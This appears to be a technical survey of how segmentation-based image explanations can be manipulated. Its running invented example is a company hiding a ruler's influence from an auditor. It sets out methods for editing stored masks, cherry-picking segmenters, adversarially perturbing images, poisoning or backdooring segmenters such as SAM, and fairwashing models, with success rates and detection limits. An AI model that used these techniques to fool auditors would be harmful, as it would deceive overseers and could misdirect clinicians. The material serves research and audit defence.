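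### Six aims

The company could try to change its explanations in several ways. The table illustrates each aim with the invented skin photograph from the previous section, in which the ruler originally scored 0.45, the lesion 0.35 and the surrounding skin 0.20.

| Aim | Change to the masks | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a region | The ruler's mask loses its most influential pixels | The ruler ranks below the lesion |
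| Inflate a region | The lesion's mask gains influential pixels from outside the lesion | The lesion seems to dominate |
| Merge two regions | One mask covers the ruler and the surrounding skin | A high score for a large, vague area |
| Split a region | Three masks cover the ruler | Three modest scores, none in the top two |
| Attach the wrong name | The ruler's mask carries the name "lesion" | A medically sensible reason with a high score |
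| Make explanations useless | Masks cut across all objects | Scattered patches without a clear meaning |

Shifting one border can achieve the first two aims together. Merging and splitting are usually ways to hide something. An attacker can attach the wrong name only if the software names its masks, as an explainer built on SAM 3 could. This requires no change to any outline, so the IoU with the original mask stays at 1.

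A provider may want to hide one region and exaggerate the importance of another to make users trust the model. In a user study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, as summarised by Baniecki and Biecek, people trusted a model less when its explanation included race or gender, and more when task-relevant features seemed important. An outsider may have other motives. Pachl and colleagues describe a hypothetical attacker who alters a CT image so that the explanation highlights a different region while the diagnosis stays the same, which could lead a radiologist to take a biopsy from the wrong place.

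Noppel and Wressnegger divide attacks on explanations by how precisely the attacker specifies the result. An *untargeted* attack makes the explanation useless by making it as different as possible from the original. A *targeted* attack aims for one fixed explanation. A *semi-targeted* attack aims for a result that depends on each image's original explanation, for example "the same scores, but with a low score for the ruler". The company in the audit would want a semi-targeted attack, because the ruler lies in a different place in every photograph.

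### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let $x$ be the original photograph, $x'$ the version that enters the software, and $f$ the explained model's probability for the predicted label. The honest partition $P$ consists of the masks $M_1, \dots, M_n$, and the explainer instead receives a partition $P'$ with masks $M'_1, \dots, M'_n$. Write $E(x', P')$ for the resulting explanation, drawn as a map in which every pixel has the score of its mask. The attacker has a target map $T$ and tries to solve

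$$\min_{x',\,P'} \; \Delta\bigl(E(x', P'),\, T\bigr)$$

subject to

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \max_u |x'_u - x_u| \le \beta, \qquad \mathrm{IoU}(M_i, M'_i) \ge \tau \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how much two maps differ, and $u$ runs over the pixels. An attacker who wants only to make the explanation useless would instead maximise its distance from the unmanipulated one. The constraints on the prediction and the image follow the usual definition of an attack on an explanation. The mask constraint is an addition for segmentation-based explanations.

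The first constraint keeps the prediction within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Many published attacks require only that the predicted label stay the same, but an auditor with a record of the original probability could notice a drop from 0.91 to 0.60. Keeping the label the same still matters because, as Noppel and Wressnegger point out, an explanation of why a picture shows a cat cannot be expected to match an explanation of why it shows a dog.

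The second constraint holds the altered photograph within the perturbation budget $\beta$, so that a person is unlikely to see the difference.

The third constraint makes the attack harder to detect by comparing the outlines with the objects or with earlier masks. In the skin example, the shift of 40 influential pixels would satisfy a limit of $\tau = 0.90$, but the 78-pixel shift needed with evenly spread contributions would narrowly violate it. Splitting the ruler into three equal parts gives parts with IoUs of at most 0.33, and merging it with the surrounding skin gives a mask whose IoU with the original ruler is only 0.08. A strict limit therefore rules out splitting and merging but still allows small border shifts. But if nobody has reference masks, the attacker can ignore this constraint.

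Even then, an attacker cannot produce every explanation. When the replacement colour is fixed, the Shapley values always add up to the same total, so the attacker can move credit from the ruler to the lesion but cannot remove it.

According to DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, researchers commonly report how well such attacks work either by averaging the distance between the manipulated explanation and the original or target, or by counting how many attacks pass a preset threshold.

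### Editing the stored masks

An attacker who edits the masks after segmentation leaves the image unchanged ($x' = x$), so the explained model returns its original prediction. The first two constraints therefore hold automatically, and only the one on the masks remains. Noppel and Wressnegger similarly observe that, in system manipulation generally, an attacker can easily preserve every prediction by letting the original model produce it.

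The attacker needs no access to the internals of the model being explained. They only have to try a change to a mask, run the explainer, and keep the change if the result is closer to the target. Pachl and colleagues write that most published attacks on explanations require knowledge of the model's architecture and weights, and they name developers and malicious insiders as people who could carry them out. Editing masks takes less technical skill, but the attacker still needs access to the files.

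In the audit, an engineer at the company could move the borders in all 100 sets of masks before the explainer runs. Overwriting the scores would be simpler, but an auditor who reran the explainer on the stored masks would discover the false numbers. If the masks were edited instead, the same check would reproduce the published scores, apart from sampling noise. The auditor would have to rerun the segmenter, with the same version and settings, and compare its masks with the stored ones to detect the edit.

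Nobody appears to have published an attack of this kind. The most similar attacks target other explainers by altering the stored example images that define a concept.

### Choosing a convenient segmenter

The provider can get a different partition without falsifying anything, by choosing the segmenter, its settings and, if it accepts them, its text prompts. The photograph and the explained model again stay the same, so the prediction cannot change. In the formal problem, $P'$ must now be a partition that one of the available options produces, so the provider has less precise control than when editing masks by hand.

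Such a choice is easy to defend, because the explainer needs a partition but no particular one. *LIMEcraft* recommends consulting a domain expert about the segmentation algorithm for each problem. That is sensible when everyone is cooperating, but it lets a dishonest provider present a convenient choice as professional judgement. The company could also be selective with text prompts. If it requests masks for "lesion", "hair" and "skin" but not "ruler", the ruler may end up in a leftover background mask even if every requested mask is accurate.

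The company's main difficulty is finding one setting that hides the ruler in many photographs. Suppose it can try 50 settings, each with a 5 per cent chance of hiding the ruler in any given photograph. If the chances were independent, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one setting worked for a single photograph, but only a 12 per cent chance that one worked for both of two photographs, and practically no chance that one worked for all of 100. In practice the chances are not independent, which helps the company, because a setting that merges small objects with their surroundings will often do so in many photographs. The company could instead choose a new setting for every photograph, but that would leave a suspicious record.

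An auditor who repeats the whole procedure with the declared settings gets the same masks and scores. Bordt and colleagues argue that tests of an explanation can at best establish whether it is consistent with the decision, and this explanation would pass such a test. The only direct evidence of intent would be a record of the settings the company tried and rejected.

Instead of manipulating the partition, a provider with full control of the system could train a second, innocent-looking model that mostly gives the same answers and explain that one, a practice known as *fairwashing*. Baniecki and Biecek cite experiments by Merrer and Trédan in which detecting this kind of deception by a remote service required an impractically large number of queries. If the auditor can only query the system remotely, manipulating the partition may therefore give the provider little extra benefit. It becomes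 more useful when the auditor has the explained model and can recalculate the scores.

The closest published case is the SHAP regrouping attack on tabular data by Hwang and colleagues. For images, researchers have shown that different segmenters lead to different explanations, but apparently not that a provider can search among segmenters for a favourable explanation.

### Altering the photograph

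An attacker who alters the image before segmentation usually has a harder task, because the segmenter and the explained model both receive the altered image $x'$. The alteration has to change the masks as the attacker intends while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. It can also affect the model's predictions on the partly hidden copies of the image that LIME uses to calculate its scores.

For a linear model, the added difficulty is small. The prediction changes by

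$$\sum_u \lambda_u\,(x'_u - x_u),$$

where $\lambda_u$ is the model's coefficient for pixel $u$. Keeping the prediction fixed means setting this sum to zero, which is a single equation. In a greyscale photograph of 10,000 pixels, that leaves 9,999 independent directions in which to change the image, within the perturbation budget. In a deep network, the sensitivity to each pixel changes along with the image, so the attacker has to correct the prediction repeatedly.

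The segmenter can also hinder an attack. SLIC and Quickshift assign each pixel entirely to one superpixel, so a very small change in brightness usually moves no border. Attacks that follow the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, then get no direction from the segmenter. An attacker could instead use a genetic algorithm, which varies many candidate images and keeps the best. Baniecki and Biecek list two works that attack explanations of image classifiers this way, without access to the model's internals. SAM is a neural network and does provide gradients.

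The difficulty disappears if the classifier and the segmenter receive separate copies of the photograph. A hospital might send the original to the classifier and a compressed copy to an outside explanation service. An attacker who altered only the second copy could steer the segmenter without changing the recorded prediction. But a careful explanation service would run the classifier on its own copy and could notice if the prediction differed.

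The company could alter the photographs before submitting them for the audit, or build the alteration into a preprocessing step that it describes as noise reduction. An auditor can prevent both by bringing new photographs and controlling the preprocessing. An auditor who has the original photographs can also detect the alteration by subtracting each original from its altered version.

Some published attacks manipulate the masks that segmentation models produce, and others change pixel-level explanations without changing the classifier's prediction. No published work appears to combine the two into a complete attack on a segmentation-based explanation.

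### Compromising the segmenter

A *backdoor* makes a model behave normally until a chosen pattern, the *trigger*, appears in its input. An attacker can create one by adding manipulated examples to the training data, which is called *poisoning*, or by training a model and distributing its weights.

Backdoor attacks on segmentation models date back to at least 2021, when Li, Li and colleagues poisoned a small proportion of the training data so that the model relabelled only the pixels of particular objects (*Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models*). *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (2023) describes a trigger that can be placed near the object instead of on it. According to *ConSeg* (2025), segmenters are generally harder to compromise than classifiers, because the attacker typically has to change the labels of all pixels in the targeted class. An attack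 on an explanation might need to relabel far fewer pixels, such as the 40 in the skin example, but it would have to target specific pixels.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Poisoning the Pixels*. Their attacker can poison a small part of the training data but does not know the model's architecture or weights. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, uses it to find an effective trigger, and then adds the trigger and false masks to some training examples. Several of the resulting errors match the aims above. The compromised model can label one object as another, or hide an object by labelling it as background. The success rate was about 94 per cent for each. The rate also depended on the object. It was 94 per cent for cars labelled as road, but only 1 per cent for trains, which were rare in the data.

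SAM returns masks without labels, so Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to change the masks themselves. Triggers distorted a mask, erased it or produced a false one, with success rates of 91 to 92 per cent.

*Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) reports a contrasting result for video models such as SAM 2. Classic backdoor methods succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time because the models kept attending to the object the user had marked and largely ignored the trigger. A method designed for these models trains the mask decoder to return a mask of the attacker's choice when the trigger appears, which is the kind of control an attack on an explanation would need. However, all these studies measured the masks, not explanations calculated from them.

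In the audit, the company could train its own segmenter on photographs in which every ruler with the company's logo is masked as part of the surrounding skin. It could then supply rulers with that logo to clinics. The logo would already be in the photograph when the classifier made its prediction, so nothing would change between the prediction and the explanation. The auditor could run the segmenter again and get the same masks, but a test with a different brand of ruler might reveal the backdoor.

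A backdoor could be difficult to detect by technical means. Zhang and colleagues tested six defences. Retraining on clean images, equal to 10 per cent of the data, reduced the success rate for hiding objects from 94 to 53 per cent, while removing up to 10 per cent of the channels in the final layer had almost no effect. Three methods for detecting poisoned images mostly performed close to chance. Comparing a downloaded file with the official release would expose weights altered after release, but not a backdoor that entered the official model through its training data.

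An outside supplier who publishes a compromised segmenter usually doesn't know which classifier or photographs it will later help to explain, and so cannot calculate which 40 pixels to move. A more realistic aim would be to make the segmenter miss a type of object or produce useless masks.

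## Can a small change to an image steer the masks?

An attacker who can alter only the photograph can break the masks of a neural segmenter such as SAM, so that they vanish or no longer fit their objects. The attacker can also steer a mask, so that it covers a chosen region. Breaking masks is enough to make an explanation useless. Moving 40 influential pixels from a ruler's mask to a lesion's requires very precise steering, because the rest of both masks has to stay in place.

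Most published attacks try to break masks, and researchers score them on how well they do so. *Robust SAM* (2025), for example, counts an attack as successful only if the average IoU between the old and new masks falls below 0.5, with both point prompts and box prompts. In the invented skin photograph, the manipulated lesion mask had an IoU of 0.95 with the original, so the change that reversed the explanation would count as a failed attack by this standard.

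### Erasing a mask and drawing another

For each prompt, SAM gives every pixel a value, and the pixels with values above zero form the mask. In *Attack-SAM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pushed these values down towards −10, which is typical of the background. They used projected gradient descent, a standard method that alters the image in small steps. Each step follows the direction that helps the attacker most, then trims any pixel change that exceeds the perturbation budget. With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, the average IoU between the old and new masks fell to 0.05, compared with 0.48 after a single larger step.

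The same method can also push values up. If $y_u(x')$ is SAM's value for pixel $u$ in the altered image $x'$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x'} \sum_u \bigl(y_u(x') - t_u\bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_u |x'_u - x_u| \le \beta,$$

where $t_u$ is a high value inside the desired mask and a low one outside it. The Attack-SAM researchers enlarged a mask until it filled the whole picture, and flipped or shifted others. They also replaced the mask of a dog with a circle, a square and the outline of a cow from another photograph.

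Moving a mask proved harder than duplicating it, because the attack also had to erase the original. In one photograph, the attack made SAM outline a person's legs when the prompt pointed at a dog, but part of the dog's mask remained. Other results had small stray fragments. The evidence for all this steering is a set of example pictures, with no success rate.

Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023), in *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, tried to make SAM return the mask it would return for a different photograph, the target image, given the same prompt. They first optimised the perturbation for 100 randomly placed point prompts at once. The resulting masks had an average IoU with the target masks of 58 per cent for those points and 47 per cent for new points. Optimising for more prompts improved the match for new points but worsened it for the training points, because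 different prompts required conflicting perturbations.

Zheng and colleagues then ignored the prompts in an improved attack, PATA. SAM encodes the image separately from the prompt, so PATA only has to make the internal features of the altered photograph resemble those of the target image. With a budget of 8/255, the average IoU with the target masks rose to 76 per cent.

That is still far from the precision that the skin example needs. Suppose the attacker wants a lesion mask of 840 pixels and gets one of the same size with an IoU of 0.76. The mask misses about 116 of the desired pixels and includes about 116 others, when the intended change was only 40 pixels. The comparison is harsh, since copying a mask from an unrelated photograph is a much bigger change than shifting a border, and a smaller change might succeed with smaller errors. But PATA also pulls the features of the entire picture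 towards another picture, so it offers no obvious way to move one border and leave the other masks alone.

Lu, Yang and Wang later tested PATA with the same budget in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, and the resulting masks still had an average IoU of 61 per cent with the originals. This is a further reason for caution, because a mask that closely matches an unrelated target should usually overlap much less with the original. Differences in the choice of masks and prompts may explain part of the discrepancy.

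### Local changes and whole partitions

A subtle attack has to leave most of the picture alone. The attack in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (Shen, Li and Wang, 2024) comes closest to this. It hides an object inside a chosen rectangle, wherever in the rectangle the user clicks, by optimising over a regular grid of points instead of a single click. On 200 photographs, the average IoU with the original masks fell to 3 per cent with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. An illustration shows a corgi that SAM can no longer outline, while the regions outside the rectangle are unaffected. Shen and colleagues did not systematically measure whether the attack leaves those regions unaffected, but an attacker who wanted to hide only the ruler would depend on this.

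Lu and colleagues wanted to stop people from cutting objects out of artworks and other pictures with a single click. Their method first warps a copy of the picture, choosing a distortion that strongly changes its structure but leaves features that a small perturbation of the original can still approach. It then alters the original so that SAM's features move towards those of the warped copy and away from those of the unaltered picture. This should steer the masks towards the warped shapes, but the published results only measure how much overlap with the correct masks was lost. On SAM-B, the smallest of the three original versions of SAM, 44 per cent of the masks fell below an overlap (IoU) of 0.5.

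Liu, Shen and Zhao (2024), in *Region-Guided Attack on the Segment Anything Model*, tried to change the whole partition. Their attack uses SAM to generate all the masks for a photograph, then builds a target map by cutting large masks into square blocks, expanding small ones, and painting each resulting region a random colour. It then alters the photograph to move its features towards those of the map and away from the original features. Splitting or enlarging masks could distort an explanation. In tests on 1,000 photographs with almost 99,000 masks, the average IoU with the original masks fell to 27 per cent on SAM-B.

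Their measurements show that the attack breaks partitions, but not whether the new masks matched the map, so it is unknown whether the attack can produce a chosen partition. An experiment that removed parts of the attack suggests that the map had a limited role. Removing it raised the average IoU only from 27 to 30 per cent. Randomly shifting, rotating and resizing the picture during the optimisation had a much larger effect, lowering the average from 47 to 30 per cent. The map did make the damage more severe, raising the share of masks with an IoU of 0.1 or less from 40 to 56 per cent.

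### Attacks computed on a different version

These attacks are easiest when the attacker has the segmenter's weights. Without them, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a similar model and hope that it *transfers*, or also works on the model in use. The attackers in the table computed their perturbations on SAM-B, and the table compares the results on that model with those on the larger SAM-H. All the attacks used a perturbation budget of 8/255. The test images and prompts differed, so small differences between rows mean little.

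| Attack | Compared with | IoU on SAM-B (%) | IoU on SAM-H (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, hiding one object | Original mask (lower is stronger) | 1.5 | 9.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, splitting and enlarging | Original mask (lower is stronger) | 26.6 | 31.0 |
| Lu and colleagues, warping | Original mask (lower is stronger) | 51.5 | 69.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues, copying another mask | Target mask (higher is stronger) | 75.7 | 26.6 |

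Attacks that break the masks can transfer well to another model, but attacks that steer them lose most of their effect. The SAM-H results from Zheng and colleagues and from Shen and colleagues both already include measures to improve transfer. Shen and colleagues' basic attack left an IoU of 41 per cent on SAM-H, which fell to 9 per cent only after they randomly varied the image's coarse and fine patterns during optimisation. For steering, a larger budget of 16/255 raised the overlap with the target on SAM-H to only 35 per cent.

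How well an attack transfers also depends on the design of the receiving model. After Shen and colleagues' improved attack, the IoU was 57 per cent on MobileSAM, a compact version of SAM, and 55 per cent on the larger version of FastSAM, which has a different architecture. They tested a few hand-picked images on Meta's online SAM service. Some attacks worked, but not for every click in the chosen region. Shen and colleagues suspected that the service processed the images first or had other countermeasures.

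Specialised segmenters adapted from SAM can also be vulnerable. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) reports that images altered with access only to SAM's encoder also disrupted downstream models on five domain-specific datasets. Keeping an adapted segmenter private may therefore not protect explanation software, because an attacker may still be able to download the public model it came from. The attack again disrupted the models' output, with no evidence that it could control where the masks went.

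### Making concepts disappear from SAM 3

An attacker can also target SAM 3's presence probability, which the model multiplies by every match score. Suppose the software keeps candidates with a final score of at least 0.5. A ruler with a match score of 0.9 and a presence probability of 0.9 has a final score of 0.81, so the software keeps it. If the presence probability drops to 0.5, the final score falls to 0.45 and the software discards the ruler, even if its outline was accurate.

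Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, built an attack around this design. It produces a universal perturbation, and the optimisation pursues four aims together:

- **Score:** lower the final scores of the strongest candidates, so that the software discards them.
- **Area:** shrink the masks that still score highly.
- **Overlap:** move those masks away from the areas that SAM 3 outlined in the unaltered picture.
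- **Features:** push the model's internal description of the picture away from the original, which affects every phrase at once.

Wang and colleagues trained the pattern on 100 images, with up to four phrases for each, and tested it on other images from five datasets. They report mask AP (average precision), a score from 0 to 100 that measures how well a model finds the right objects and outlines them. With a budget of 8/255, the average score fell from 59.43 to 18.73. The attack had little effect at 4/255, where the score was 56.73, but at 16/255 the score fell to 5.81.

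Targeting only the presence probability did less damage than its role as a multiplier suggests, leaving mask AP at 57.34. Targeting only the match scores reduced mask AP to 37.45, and only the combined attack achieved the full effect. Of the attack's four aims, disturbing the features contributed most.

The same pattern also lowered mask AP on SAM 3.1 from 45.75 to 13.66 without further training. In video, altering only the first frame lowered mask AP on the later, unaltered frames by 4 points, because the model carries information forward from earlier frames.

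Wang and colleagues retrained several older attacks on SAM 3 with the same budget and data, with uneven results. DarkSAM, a universal attack from 2024 designed to make the original SAM segment nothing, left mask AP at 59.52, no lower than without an attack. The region-level attack by Shen and colleagues left it at 58.46. UAP-SAM2, which *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) introduced against SAM 2, reduced it only to 56.82. But GRAT, another method from 2024, reduced it to 21.76, close to the new attack's result, which shows that an attack can do serious damage without targeting the presence mechanism.

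*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports even stronger results with an attack called AdvPCS. The attack also uses one fixed pattern, with a slightly larger budget of 10/255, and suppresses both the presence estimate and the scores of individual candidates. Training searches for the prompts that are hardest to defeat. For text, it generates several phrases with similar meanings and attacks the one that makes SAM 3 most confident. For points and boxes, it varies the position or size.

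With text prompts, the attack reduced the average IoU between the predicted and correct masks from 78 to 4 per cent on images and from 70 to 5 per cent on video. These are averages over SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and a smaller model, EfficientSAM3. On images, SAM 3 fell from 88 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, while EfficientSAM3 fell to 11 per cent. The attack was less effective with box prompts. On one video dataset, the average IoU was still 37 per cent after the attack, probably because a box gives the model a location even when the concept seems absent.

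Zhou and colleagues found a strong effect even at 4/255, where the attack by Wang and colleagues achieved little. In their tests, UAP-SAM2, which some of them had helped to develop, reduced SAM 3's average IoU on images from 82 to 12 per cent, but Wang and colleagues found that it barely affected mask AP. One possible reason is the amount of training. Zhou and colleagues made 15 passes over 1,500 images, while Wang and colleagues made one pass over 100 images, with two updates per image. The studies also used different measures and datasets. The weak result at 4/255 may therefore reflect a short optimisation, so it is poor evidence that such small changes are harmless.

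### Why disappearance is a blunt tool

A universal pattern that suppresses concepts in general would remove the ruler's mask from the skin photograph, but probably the lesion's as well. A doctor who asks for "lesion" and gets no mask for a clearly visible lesion has reason to distrust the software. Suppressing only "ruler" would serve the attacker better, but neither study tested such a selective attack. Wang and colleagues also chose not to study the opposite error, in which the model finds a concept that is absent, so their work doesn't show whether an attacker could make SAM 3 label a ruler as a lesion.

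There appears to be no published attack on SAM 2 or SAM 3 that alters only the image and shifts part of a mask's border while keeping most of the mask intact. An attacker might try adapting the method from Attack-SAM by taking the original mask as the target, reassigning 40 pixels, and penalising any other change. The mask decoder's values for pixels near a border are often close to zero, so a small change could be enough to flip them. This should be easier than producing a cow-shaped mask on a picture of a dog, but that is an inference from how the decoder works and needs to be tested.

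Explainers also differ from the interactive use that most of these attacks assume, where someone clicks on an object at a point the attacker can't predict. An explainer that masks a whole picture typically sends SAM a fixed grid of points, which an attacker can copy from the software's settings. But many of those points fall on the same object, and the software then selects among the overlapping masks. The altered border would have to appear in whichever mask the software keeps, and Zheng and colleagues found that optimising for many prompts at once made each result less exact.

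### Tipping pixels between superpixels

SLIC assigns pixels to centres by colour and position, without learned weights, so anyone can calculate how it will respond to a change. Consider a pixel of colour $c$ that belongs to centre A but lies near the border with centre B. Let $a$ and $b$ be the colours of the two centres, and let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the pixel's combined distances from them. The pixel stays with A as long as the margin

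$$G = D_B^2 - D_A^2$$

is positive. If the attacker changes the pixel's colour by $e$ and the centres stay fixed, the squares of $e$ cancel and the new margin is

$$G' = G + 2\,e \cdot (a - b).$$

The smallest colour change that brings the pixel to a tie is therefore

$$\|e\| = \frac{G}{2\,\|a - b\|},$$

and any further change in the same direction moves it to B. The most vulnerable pixels are those already near a tie between two centres of clearly different colours.

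The table gives four invented greyscale examples. SLIC measures lightness on a scale from 0 to 100, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of about 3. In each example, the pixel is 6 pixels from centre A and 10 from centre B, the centres started 16 pixels apart, and the compactness setting $m$ is 10.

| Lightness of A and B | Lightness of the pixel | Change needed | Possible with a change of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
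| 40 and 60 | 48 | 2.6 | Yes |
| 40 and 60 | 44 | 6.6 | No |
| 50 and 52 | 51 | 6.3 | No |
| 30 and 90 | 35 | 25.2 | No |

The pixel in the first row is nearly halfway between the two colours, as often happens along a blurred edge. In the third row, the centres' colours are so similar that changing the pixel alters both distances almost equally, so its position decides which centre is nearer. The last row resembles a sharp edge between a dark lesion and a white ruler, where only the few pixels of intermediate brightness can be attacked. If brightness along a 40-pixel stretch of such an edge were spread evenly between 30 and 90, and position favoured neither side, only about two pixels would be on the ruler's side and within 3 units of the tie.

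Raising the compactness setting $m$ from 10 to 20 gives position more weight and increases the change needed in the first row from 2.6 to 4.5. A small $m$ therefore makes superpixel borders more sensitive to small changes in colour, as well as making them follow edges closely.

An attacker could also darken nearly all pixels in both superpixels by 3 units, which would lower both centres and the tie between their colours by about the same amount. Brightening the border pixel by 3 at the same time would raise it by almost 6 units relative to the tie. But the darker centres could also move the superpixels' borders with their other neighbours.

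Two later steps of SLIC complicate the calculation further. Each recalculation of the centres can enlarge or undo an early change. SLIC then merges isolated pixels into the superpixel around them, which would undo any reassignment of scattered pixels inside a superpixel, so the attacker would have to move a connected strip along the border.

The attacker doesn't need a gradient for this. They can calculate the margin of every border pixel, alter the pixels that need the smallest change, rerun SLIC and correct the result. They could also obtain a gradient by replacing the all-or-nothing choice of centre with gradual weights during the optimisation, then check the altered photograph with ordinary SLIC.

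None of the attacks on SAM and its successors tests this route, and no published attack appears to steer superpixel borders to change an explanation. *LIMEcraft* reports that accidental noise can greatly alter superpixels, which shows that the borders are sensitive, but random noise moves them without regard to what they enclose. The formula indicates which pixels an attacker could move with the smallest change to the image. Whether those pixels contribute enough to the prediction to change the order of the attribution scores depends on the photograph and the explained model.

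## Can an explanation be changed while the prediction stays the same?

Researchers have repeatedly changed explanations that score single pixels or abstract concepts while barely changing the predictions. They did this by altering the image, the explained model, or the example pictures that define a concept. None of these attacks interferes with segmentation masks, but an attack on masks must also leave the prediction nearly unchanged.

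### Altering the image

*Gradient explanations* score each pixel by how strongly the network's output responds to a tiny change in that pixel. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for small perturbations that change these explanations but keep the predicted label. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs. One attack lowered the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest. Another moved the centre of mass of the scores as far as possible, and a third concentrated the scores in a chosen region.

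The label stayed the same for every photograph, and the network's confidence did not change significantly. The first two attacks disrupted the ranking of the pixels far more than random noise did, and integrated gradients were the hardest to manipulate. But when Ghorbani and colleagues added random noise by raising or lowering every pixel by 8 brightness steps, on average less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the explanation changed much less. A test of an attack on an explanation should therefore compare it with noise of the same size.

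In one example of the third attack, the network correctly labelled a photograph "trailer truck", and a perturbation of 8/255 moved the explanation to a cloud above the truck. Ghorbani and colleagues used the superpixel algorithm SLIC to outline the cloud as the target, but the attack itself worked on the pixel scores. They give examples of this attack but no success rate.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, prescribed the whole explanation. They took two random ImageNet photographs, calculated the explanation of one, and altered the other until its explanation looked the same. If $h(x')$ is the explanation of the altered image, $h^t$ the target and $g$ the network's output, their method minimises

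$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the importance of keeping the output constant. They repeated this for 100 images with each of six explainers on the network VGG-16. All the altered photographs kept their original label, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. In one illustration, a photograph of a dog has the explanation of a photograph of a cat. Three other networks gave comparable results.

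### Why a gradient can change when the output does not

All images for which the network produces the same output form a surface in the space of possible images. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to this surface. An attacker who moves the image along the surface keeps the output constant, but the gradient changes direction wherever the surface curves.

For example, in two dimensions, suppose the output is constant along a circle of radius $r$. Moving a distance $s$ along the circle turns the gradient by $s/r$ radians. With a radius of 10, a move of 0.1 turns it by about half a degree, but with a radius of 0.1, the same move turns it by 57 degrees. An attacker therefore needs a smaller change to the input where the curve is tighter.

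Dombrowski and colleagues proved a general version for gradients scaled to length 1:

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0).$$

Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby images with the same output, $d$ is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Their surfaces consist of flat pieces joined at sharp kinks, where the curvature has no limit, so the bound applies to networks that use a smoother function instead. Dombrowski and colleagues used such a function to compute their attack, then tested the altered images on the original network. Based on the bound, they also proposed smoothing as a defence.

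Ghorbani and colleagues explain the weakness in a similar way. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, where the matrix $H$ describes how the gradient varies from point to point. In a very simple non-linear model, the perturbation that most changes the explanation also changes the prediction. Their measurements on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images indicate that in a deeper network, the direction that most changes the explanation can be perpendicular to the one that most changes the prediction, so an attacker can change the explanation without changing the prediction.

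This argument does not directly apply to LIME and SHAP, because the gradient at one point can change direction sharply without much effect on the predictions for partly hidden copies of the image. An attack on masks can also succeed when an attack on gradients cannot. In a linear model, $H$ is zero, so no perturbation can change the gradient, but moving a mask's border still changes the attribution scores.

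### An attack without access to the model

Both of these attacks require the network's weights. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes a single-step black-box attack that needs only the model's predictions and explanations. If the model labels a photograph "dog" and its second choice is "cat", the attacker takes a picture that the model very confidently labels "cat". The attacker then uses the explainer to find the parts of the cat picture that most support that label, and blends them faintly into the dog photograph.

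Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet photographs with two networks, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B16. They measured the change in the explanation as the sum of the absolute changes in all scores divided by the sum of the original scores, so it can exceed 100 per cent. The table shows their results for DeepLIFT SHAP, which approximates Shapley values for single pixels, when the attack blended in the top 10 per cent of the supporting features.

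| Network | Blending strength | Explanation change, attack (%) | Confidence change, attack (%) | Explanation change, noise (%) | Confidence change, noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.03 | 37.6 | 1.06 | 35.4 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.12 | 70.6 | 5.02 | 67.5 | 2.08 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.03 | 71.9 | 1.08 | 31.5 | 0.18 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.12 | 145.2 | 5.12 | 84.8 | 1.01 |

On ResNet-18, the attack changed the explanation barely more than noise did, and noise changed it more when the attack blended in only the top 1 or 5 per cent. On ViT-B16, the attack changed the explanation much more than noise did at the same setting. But noise at strength 0.12 changed it more than the attack did at 0.03, for about the same change in confidence. The attack's advantage therefore depends on it being harder to see than the stronger noise. Pesce and colleagues measured visibility with SSIM, an index of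 structural similarity between images, and did not report testing it with people. At equal strength, the attack altered the image slightly more than noise did.

The attack also isn't designed to produce a particular explanation. It could make an explanation useless, but someone who wants the explanation to attribute the prediction to a lesion instead of a ruler needs more control.

### Altering the explained model

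A provider can leave every image alone and alter the model. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank whose loan model multiplies an applicant's gender by 0.9 and their income by 0.1. A gradient explanation reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 40 per cent of income. For every real applicant,

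$$0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes} = 0,$$

so the bank can add any multiple of this expression to the model without changing a single decision. If it adds 1,000 times the expression, the coefficients become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. The explanation now suggests that the decision depends on the applicant's finances.

Images offer the same freedom on a larger scale. Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations, and training determines the model's behaviour only there. A gradient explanation measures the model's sensitivity in many directions, most of which lead away from natural images. Anders and colleagues proved that if the data lie on a $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional space, another model exists that gives identical outputs on the data but has almost any desired gradient explanation. After rescaling, the mean squared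 difference from the desired explanation is at most $d/D$.

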